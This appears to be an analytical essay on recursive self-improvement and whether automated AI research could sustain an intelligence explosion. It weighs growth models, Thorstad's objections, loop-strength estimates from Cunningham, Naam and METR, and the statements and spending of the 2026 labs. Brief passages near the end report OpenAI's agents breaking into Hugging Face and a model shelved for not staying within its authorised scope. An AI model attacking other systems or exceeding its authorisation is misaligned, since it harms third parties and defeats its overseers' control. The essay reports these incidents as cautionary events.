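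| Chip design | Design the chip, manufacture it in existing factories, install it | One to a few years |
| Chip production | Develop new manufacturing machines, build factories, secure energy and materials | Several years |
| Revenue | Sell the better product, raise money, buy chips, build data centres | Months to years |

Software can improve fastest because nothing physical has to be built. A company can change a model's harness, the program that gives it instructions and tools, without training anything, but training a new model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, treat this training time as one of the main obstacles to runaway progress. They still base their case on software. Sceptics had often asked whether AI could build better chips fast enough, and Eth and Davidson answered that it might not have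 to, because better software gets more out of existing chips.

The feedback loops through chips are slower but may go further, because they add computing power instead of using existing power better. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), a review, describes the extreme case, in which AI replaces all the labour needed to make computers, in effect manufacturing itself. The review found no research that gave a time frame for this. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) extends the idea to the whole economy. A company cannot use this year's profits to double the number of human workers in the economy, but if AI can substitute for them, it can use those profits to buy more AI workers. Doubling both machines and AI workers would double output even if technology did not improve. If research also improved the technology, output would more than double, and growth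 could accelerate.

Part of the revenue loop is already operating. Better models attract customers, whose money pays for chips to train the next models. Cunningham and colleagues think it is self-evident that this is happening within individual companies, though they expect the wider economic loops to be slower than those in software.

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1. A software loop of 0.7 would fade on its own, but economic loops totaling 0.4 would bring the sum to 1.1. Progress would then accelerate, but at a pace that depends heavily on how fast the company can get new chips. This differs from the overnight runaway of science fiction, and the two call for different evidence. An observer could detect the software loop by comparing progress while the stock of chips is held fixed, while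 the economic loops would show up in the growth of that stock.

Feedback of this kind already exists without causing runaway growth, which is a reason for some scepticism. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the examples of teachers who teach the next teachers and better chips that run better chip-design software. It also compares AI to a manufacturer that invests its profits in research, becomes more efficient and earns more to invest. No such company has taken over the world, because a dollar spent on research can return less than a dollar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) accepts the comparison with chips but argues that AI differs in degree. Design software helps human engineers, who remain the scarce input. If AI replaces researchers in a growing share of tasks, every software advance speeds up a growing share of the work. How much AI differs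 from design software therefore depends on how large that share becomes.

### When AI does only part of the work

If AI makes 80% of a research project instant and the remaining 20% takes as long as before, the project takes a fifth of the time. The speed-up is at most fivefold, however good the AI becomes. In general, if AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k). With 80% of the work done ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast.

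The last tasks to be automated therefore matter most. Going from 80% to 90% automation raises the limit from fivefold to tenfold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it from tenfold to a hundredfold. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* reaches similar figures by treating automation as added staff. Automating half of the tasks is roughly like doubling the staff, and automating 90% is like having ten times as many people, because everyone can move to the remaining tasks. This estimate may be too high, since a good programmer whose coding has been automated is not necessarily good at choosing experiments.

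Partial automation also weakens the feedback loop. Better AI speeds up only the part of a project that AI does, so r has to be multiplied by that part's current share of the project's time. At the start this share is 80%, which reduces an r of 1.2 to 0.96, already too low for a runaway. Once AI does its part ten times as fast, the share falls to 29%, which reduces the same r to about 0.34. With an r of 2, progress would accelerate at first, but the acceleration would end once AI had become four times as fast at its part, because the human part would then take up half the time.

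Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and consider them likely, because AI will be better at improving some components of a model's training than others. In their example, two processes use equal amounts of compute at first. If AI reduces one process's use to almost nothing, total compute use falls by only about half. Another spurt can begin when AI learns to improve the other process, so growth could come in several bursts with slower stretches between them.

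It is hard to say how much of AI research AI can take over. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Most benchmarks test software engineering, which covers only part of this. The tasks also change as AI takes them over. People who used to write code may spend their days checking AI's code, and that could become the new 20% left to humans. On the other hand, researchers can avoid a slow step by choosing projects that need less of it. The fivefold limit holds for a fixed set of tasks, but a laboratory under competitive pressure would change its tasks.

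### Researchers and experiments

Smarter AI alone cannot make testing research ideas instant, because researchers have to train models to test them, and this takes compute. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%. A laboratory with a million AI researchers could therefore still lack the chips to test their ideas.

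The outcome then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and extra researchers without it add nothing. At an elasticity of 1, extra researchers always help, but less than proportionally. If researchers and compute have equal weight, doubling the researchers while compute stays fixed raises the research input by 41%. This weighting halves the feedback, so r would have to exceed 2 for a runaway.

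If the elasticity of substitution between thought and experiments is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits research. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, for example, even infinitely many AI researchers would at most double the research input. Above 1, there is no such limit, because enough thought can make up for any shortage of experiments. Small differences around 1 therefore determine whether research speeds up briefly or explosively, but nobody has reliably measured the elasticity for AI research.

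The same constraint appears in development budgets. These sources cite estimates that staff account for between 18% and a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If AI researchers did nothing more than replace human ones, at no cost, the savings could increase spending on everything else by at most half.

Eth and Davidson's main reply, according to a summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, and the original condition, r above 1, applies again unchanged.

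The reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a given quality. If they have to test ideas on models close to the frontier, each new generation of experiments will use up the compute the last one saved. Some methods work on small models but fail on large ones. Better researchers could reduce the problem by choosing experiments well and learning more from each. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* grants that superhuman researchers would probably do both, but still predicts that the shortage of compute will hold them back. The reply and the objection both depend on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, so researchers could settle much of this dispute by testing that directly.

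### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad makes five objections to the singularity hypothesis, and most correspond to a particular quantity in the model.

Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find is about β. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problems themselves.

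He is right about that, but a positive β does not prevent a runaway if it is smaller than λ. His own example of Moore's law illustrates this. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r roughly 5. In Solomonoff's story of AI speeding up its own computers, if ideas got harder to find at this rate, the infinity would arrive after about 4.7 years instead of four. The calculation ignores the factories that every new generation of chips needs, and r for AI software could be much lower. But it shows that the objection that ideas get harder to find needs an estimate of how much harder. The drug example is an even weaker analogy, because a new drug does not discover other drugs.

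The bottleneck objection is that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can become. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, notes that if a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. He applies this to the whole process of self-improvement, including mining, power supply and the construction of factories. It is a strong argument against feedback loops that depend on producing better chips. The software loop avoids the mines and factories but still depends on experiments and, for now, on human judgement. Even with such a bottleneck, the speed-up could be large, since a tenfold increase would mean a decade of progress in a year.

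The model represents physical constraints as a ceiling on A or a fixed supply of compute. Thorstad points to chips, whose transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom and overheat if engineers pack them too densely. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist but thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near them, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the maximum. His argument makes machines far more intelligent than people plausible, but it doesn't show how far software can improve while running on today's chips, and the fastest loop depends on that.

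Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In the model, this relationship is the link between efficiency and ability. The scaling law is similar, since each tenfold rise in compute lowers the loss by less than the last.

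This objection is weaker than it appears. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. A gain of 400 points in chess rating makes a player's odds of winning ten times better, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Even if ability rises by only one fixed step for each doubling of efficiency, the steps come ever faster when r is above 1. The loop can also run without any gain in ability, since twice as many equally clever AI researchers still do more research. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" to distinguish it from an explosion of intelligence itself, which he notes nobody has properly modelled. The distinction matters because a large crowd of mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one very good researcher would have had.

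The remaining objection concerns the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a model in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad says that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the hypothesis as he defines it requires growth to accelerate until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He is right to demand strong evidence for that version, and neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's example of Turing provides it. The claim that automated research would speed up through ten doublings of software efficiency is much weaker. It requires r to stay above 1 over a thousandfold gain, after allowing for delays from work that still depends on people and experiments, and researchers can check the first part of that range against the record of AI research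 so far.

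## Whether the feedback is strong enough today

To estimate r, the feedback strength, from past progress, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort, with both on a logarithmic scale. This works as long as efficiency grows at a steady pace. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. If efficiency triples while research effort only doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. AI companies publish neither rate, so the estimate depends heavily on what researchers measure instead.

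### Returns to research

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed the methods for such estimates in *Estimating idea production* (2024). Cunningham and colleagues cite this survey and Eth and Davidson's work as evidence that past software progress would have slowed if the research staff had stopped growing. Such a slowdown would mean that ideas get harder to find, but a growing population of AI researchers might still find them fast enough.

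In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson compared software progress with growth in the number of researchers. They judged that progress had probably been faster, which would put r above 1 and make the feedback strong enough. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is more cautious, saying that r could be below 1 but that there is a good chance it is higher.

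The weak point in Eth and Davidson's estimate is that it uses the number of researchers to stand for all research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that the staff of frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year, while the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If efficiency tripled each year, r would be 1.6 measured against a staff that doubled, but only 0.9 measured against the chips. Some of the progress that Eth and Davidson credit to people may therefore have come from the extra experiments that more chips allowed, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not be able to run those.

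According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more research spending than the one before, and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Like Thorstad's figures on drugs and chips, this finding doesn't show that r is below 1.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

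Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for missing compute. They used data from 2014 to 2024 to see how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded when the price of compute changed relative to researchers' wages. If that relative price halves, a company with an elasticity of substitution of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much.

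They fitted the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they used the raw amount of compute, researchers and compute came out as substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. When they accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models, the two came out as complements, so a shortage would stop it. Experiment size matters because a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more than before if each experiment has to be ten times larger.

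The data cannot show which version is right, because Anthropic and DeepSeek did not exist for most of the period and the series ends before AI agents did much research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) therefore calls for direct tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost no progress, compute is the bottleneck, but managers can only guess about conditions they have never worked under.

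### The 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem of substitution by asking how much total research effort rises when models improve, whatever the mechanism. Their measure of the feedback has three factors:

loop strength = r × (ECI points gained from better efficiency) × (gain in research effort per ECI point)

Progress sustains its own acceleration when the product is above 1. They set r at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the second factor at 6.5, the number of ECI points models gain when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a tenfold increase brings about 15 points. They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

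With these values, each ECI point has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not then shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, another recent model, reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. The loop strength is then about 0.56, so the loop would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

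The fourfold uplift is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold uplift over the same 16 points would give a loop strength of 0.28.

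Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), describe the model's calibration as very loose and a first draft. They consider the link from AI capability to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the model, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's five to ten times

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He credits the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper contains a method that leads to his range without surveying staff.

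This method treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much this adds to the whole research effort depends on how much AI researchers contribute to it. A company that spends its money efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, so the share of the research budget that goes to running AI can stand in for that contribution. No company has published this share. A reconstruction that assumes one tenth gives Naam's range:

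| Line | Value |
|---|---|
| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort (r) | 1 |
| ECI points per e-fold gain in efficiency | 6.5 |
| Gain in effective AI researchers per ECI point | 15% to 30% |
| Share of research spending that goes to running AI (assumed) | 10% |
| Gain in total research effort per ECI point (15% to 30% of the 10% share) | 1.5% to 3% |
| Loop strength (1 × 6.5 × 0.015 to 0.03) | 0.10 to 0.20 |
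| Increase needed to reach 1 | 5 to 10 times |

The survey gives a similar result after one correction. A fourfold uplift for staff raises total research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs compute. If staff account for a third of research costs and the other inputs stay the same, total effort rises only 1.6-fold, which gives a loop strength of 0.19. If staff account for 18%, the loop strength is 0.10. Cunningham and colleagues mention this difference but don't account for it in their 9% figure, which is therefore better read as an upper estimate.

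Naam also uses figures from OpenAI in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, which reports that token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If this increase came with a 16-point rise in the ECI, the loop strength would again be 0.19. But the number of experiments is a crude measure of research. Researchers who choose better experiments can learn more from the same number, and some of the tokens may have gone into larger experiments or other work.

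The assumption that running AI takes up a tenth of research spending matters most, and that share could change quickly. If an ECI point is worth 30% more AI researchers and the other values stay the same, running AI would have to take up just over half of research spending for the loop to reach 1. If a point is worth only 15% more, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%. It would have reached 10% if it started at 0.1%, or 50% if it started at 0.5%.

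Naam also disputes the assumption that research output grows at least in proportion to research labour, which could make even his own estimate too generous. Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which corresponds to a λ of 1 in the growth model. Naam also cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, a λ of about 1.4. He thinks the returns to parallel AI agents are far lower and may be logarithmic, so that each doubling of their number adds only the same fixed amount. He has a point about copies of one model, which may all try the same ideas, but the objection is weaker for improvements in the model itself.

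### What the findings from Anthropic change

Naam published his estimate before METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. These findings are mainly relevant to the gain in research effort per ECI point.

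As a rough calculation, suppose that Anthropic's earlier pace was 14 ECI points a year, the same as the industry's, and that it has doubled. AI would then be responsible for 80% of the extra 14 points, or about 11. At 6.5 points per e-fold gain in efficiency, efficiency would have to grow about 17-fold a year instead of threefold, which is 2.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

If λ is 1, AI must have raised research effort at least 2.6-fold. The rise could be larger, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If the pace rose steadily over a year, efficiency would end up at 2.4 times its old trend. With r at 1, further gains would then be 2.4 times as hard to find, and research effort would have had to rise about sixfold. Anthropic would have gained about 21 ECI points during that year, so the loop strength would be between 0.3 and 0.6.

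On these assumptions, Anthropic's loop would have to be about two to three times stronger to sustain itself, rather than Naam's five to ten times. His broader conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself still holds, because the pace can double without a loop strength above 1.

The calculation relies on METR's guess of 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but more compute for experiments could have a similar effect. Critics quoted by Hyperdimensional think that growing spending on compute drives Anthropic's gains. Anthropic also measures its progress on its own index, whose points may differ in size from the ECI's. The simple formula for r assumes a steady pace, so it no longer applies to a company whose progress is speeding up.

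### Rival estimates of algorithmic efficiency

All these results also depend on how fast efficiency grows, and estimates of that differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collected several. For each estimate, the table shows what r would be if research effort triples every year, and how much research effort each ECI point would then have to add for the loop to sustain itself.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
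|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and others (2025), first training stage, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Gundlach and others (2025), first training stage, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Ho and others (2024), first training stage | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill and others (2025), all stages | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho (2026), all stages | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The lower ones cover only the first stage, text prediction, while the tenfold estimate also covers later stages such as reinforcement learning. But the 3.5-fold estimate covers all stages too, so the stages covered don't fully explain the spread. The compute figures for recent models are also mostly guesses, and a wrong guess makes the efficiency estimate wrong.

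The reason is that researchers infer efficiency rather than observe it. They estimate how much a model should have improved from its compute alone, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. But the rest also includes other gains, such as those from better training data, and the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, r for algorithms alone is lower than the table suggests, although AI could also help produce the data.

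The 9% implied by Anthropic's survey falls short of the threshold whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year, once the 2026 paper's numbers are adjusted to match the ECI's actual rise of 14 points a year. Without that adjustment, the tenfold estimate lowers the threshold to 7%, which seems to overturn the paper's main conclusion. But if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, the paper's figure of 6.5 points per e-fold gain gives a rise of about 25 points a year. Matching the actual rise requires lowering that figure to about 3.6, which raises the threshold to 13%. The threefold estimate gives nearly 18 points a year, and the same adjustment raises its threshold from 15% to 19%.

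A deeper problem is that, as Gundlach and others found, methods have improved big models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. With compute at 10 and algorithm quality at 1,000, capability is 100. Doubling compute raises it to 400, but doubling algorithm quality has no effect. In this case, a company that looked only at its past progress would credit some of it to its algorithms, yet with a fixed stock of chips, even a million brilliant AI researchers could not improve its models further by inventing better algorithms.

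Real models are far from that extreme, but the finding weakens the case for runaway progress from software alone. The loop strengths above assume that an efficiency gain improves a model as much as an equal gain in compute. If many methods help only when compute also grows, past progress overstates what a laboratory could achieve with the chips it has.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones. With compute fixed, the companies would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do today. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on how much the companies would find if they looked.

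### Averages and the latest models

The survey-based estimate is an average over 16 ECI points, so it can hide a loop that has recently become self-sustaining. Suppose AI had multiplied research effort by 1.5 after the first ten points and by 4 after all 16. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last six would be 16% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is in fact increasing, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

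The gain per point could also shrink if experiments or human judgement become the bottleneck. The value of r could also change, because its past values describe human researchers working on the methods of their time. A new training method could open up many easy improvements, or an old one could run out of them. The estimates therefore make it more likely than not that the loop was below 1 in mid-2026, but they are weak evidence of where it will be after another 16 points.

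Better data would narrow the range considerably. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how many researchers they employ, how they divide their compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. They consider all three relatively easy to collect. If companies also separated the cost of running AI researchers from the cost of experiments, a measured share could replace the assumed tenth that the reconstruction of Naam's estimate depends on.

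## What the competitors say and do

The people who run the laboratories know many of the figures that Cunningham, Naam and others have to guess, such as how much of a research budget goes to running AI, so what they say and do about self-improvement could be informative. But they also want to attract investors, recruit researchers and influence laws. A statement or act is weak evidence that a company is aiming for an intelligence explosion if a company that wanted only better products would say or do the same.

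### Altman and Hassabis on the singularity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the boldest claims. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that humanity was past the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns, and that "the takeoff has started". The rest of the essay is much milder. Altman expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and he describes progress as a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is close to Kurzweil's view, and someone who expects only better language models could accept most of it.

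The essay also makes Good's argument, though cautiously. Altman thought that the most important thing about advanced AI might be its use in AI research, because progress would be quite different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year. AI could not yet rewrite itself without people, so he called the help it gave in 2025 "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also pointed to the slower loops, through revenue and robots that might build chip factories, but he did not estimate how strong any of them was.

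Altman went further on 25 July 2026, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and adding that he had been waiting for it his whole life. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered him within a week in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and surpasses human intelligence, and argue that language models do neither. A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The OpenAI models that had just broken into the AI platform Hugging Face were the same after the attack as before it, and improving them would take another training run with data that people select. Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, since a model can draft a contract better than nearly everyone and still fail at things any child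 can do.

In Good's loop, a machine designs a better machine and need not change itself, so fixed parameters do not refute his argument. Riemer and Peter accept that models already write code and generate training data for AI systems, which is how such a loop would begin, although people still start every round. The loop also does not require intelligence to be a single scale, since skill at AI research alone could be enough. But Altman's remark is still poorly supported. The estimates for mid-2026 put the feedback below the strength needed to sustain itself, and a podcast comment is no reason to revise them.

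Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, was vaguer when he closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview hours later for *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), he said that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand. He also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

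In June, at an event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis said that in ten years people would realise that they were standing in the foothills now. Nobody can test that claim today, because early progress towards a singularity would look like any other progress until the singularity arrived. He first used the foothills line to end a two-hour presentation of new models, a smarter search box and smart glasses, so it served as advertising whether or not he believed it.

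Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements sound like "hustles" or "pitches". The suspicion is fair, because talking about a singularity is easy and may help a company raise money, even if its aims are ordinary. Plans with dates and budgets deserve more weight than such talk.

### Plans to automate AI research

In October 2025, Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI might have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust" of the company's research programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. By its definition, the intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that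 would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI wrote the definition and judged its own work, so the announcement is weak evidence of how good the intern is, but better evidence of what the company intends. A company that wanted only better products might build the same intern, because many customers would pay for one, but it would have less reason to centre its research programme on automating its own research and set a date for doing so. OpenAI also presents the work as progress toward recursive self-improvement, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company admits it does not know how to achieve the full version safely.

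Google's leaders describe similar work in different terms. In October 2026, as Google opened its flagship model Gemini 4 Argon to the public, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. Later that month, chief executive Sundar Pichai told a podcast that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI". The two remarks are compatible, since Brin was talking about the start of a process and Pichai about its end, although Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* presents Brin's view as the more optimistic. Pichai also agreed that self-improvement loops were already running in parts of model development, with human researchers in them.

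Brin's claim is harder to reconcile with Google's safety report on Argon. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the report found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and attributed Argon's better-than-expected results to more investment and computing power. Yet on 30 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement had sped up Gemini's development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He was speaking six weeks after the report and was also discussing newer models, so the situation may have changed. Until Google publishes figures to support him, the safety report is the better evidence, though Google was about to release the model and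 had an interest in finding the risk low.

Google is trying to build the loop, whether or not it works yet. Vihan Jain leads the company's work on recursive self-improvement and AI for science. In an October post quoted in the iXBT article, Jain wrote that the flywheel speeds up when the team that refines a trained model asks for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips. If teams do make that choice, they value additional AI labour more than additional experiments, which is the opposite of what we would expect if compute were the bottleneck. One manager's remark is weak evidence, but Google could easily check it against its internal requests.

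### Where the money and the chips go

A belief in better products can explain most of the enormous spending that many people associate with a race to superintelligence. In *Three Observations*, a post from February 2025, Altman made a case for continued growth in investment that does not depend on AI improving AI. He argued that each tenfold increase in the resources used to train and run a model raises its intelligence by the same amount, and that the economic value of these steps grows faster than exponentially. If every step made AI ten times as valuable, revenue would just keep pace with costs. If one step made it twenty times as valuable and the next forty times, larger models would be increasingly profitable. Altman concluded that he saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop in the near future.

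The same reasoning lies behind Altman's September 2025 post proposing a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. In it he called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". A week later OpenAI launched a new video app, Sora, and within days Altman wrote that the company would "somehow" have to make money from it. He had claimed in June that OpenAI was a superintelligence research company before anything else, but it was also spending scarce computing power on entertainment.

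Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and Mint notes that investors are worried about the return. It is hard to infer the company's aim from the total, because the same kinds of chips serve search users, businesses that rent computing power and researchers who train models. Google's division of the chips among these uses is better evidence. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Pichai says that the cloud business, which had grown 82% in the latest quarter, is giving up revenue in the short term so that frontier AI has enough compute. In Mathur's (2026) *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Kavukcuoglu likewise says that "being at the frontier is priority zero".

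A company that cared only about this year's sales would rent out those chips, but one that expected to sell next year's models might keep them, just as a drug company pays for research that will earn nothing for years. The choice shows that Google puts a very high value on being at the frontier, whether it expects a singularity or better models to sell. Pichai also pointed out that the compute available in 2026 reflects decisions he made in 2024, when AI was much less capable. Today's orders for chips and data centres are therefore a better guide to what executives expect around 2028 than to what they have seen so far.

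OpenAI's use of its own models raises the same question on a smaller scale. Help Net Security reports that by mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher who worked with coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. Running the agents costs OpenAI less than that, but while chips are short, it cannot sell the computing power its researchers use. The company evidently thinks that faster work on its next models is worth the lost sales. But many software firms also spend heavily on coding agents, so OpenAI differs from an ordinary product company only by degree in this respect.

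Companies also have models that the public cannot use yet. Brin said in his October video that Google would be a couple of models further on by the time people watched it. Any company that tests its products before release will have such a gap. Withholding a model that a company could safely sell, because it was more useful for building its successor, would suggest more than routine testing. Outsiders can rarely tell these reasons apart, and Anthropic's conduct that autumn fits neither. It postponed full internal use of a new frontier model and paused general releases, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* in The Straits Times.

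### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in 2026, although losing time is a serious disadvantage in a race. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security and monitoring. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that this came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), also reported that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

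A company that wanted only good products might have done the same. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes to protect their customers and avoid lawsuits. Agents that attack other companies are a legal risk to their maker, and few businesses would want a model that goes beyond its instructions. Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra also set OpenAI back less than it first seemed to, because the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

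Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a recall. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than a hundred other employees were following.

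The delay of at least six weeks is almost half as long as the longest lead any model has held on the ECI since GPT-4's lead. At the industry's pace of 14 points a year, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points, and at twice that pace, about 3.2. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for part of the delay, so the real loss is probably smaller.

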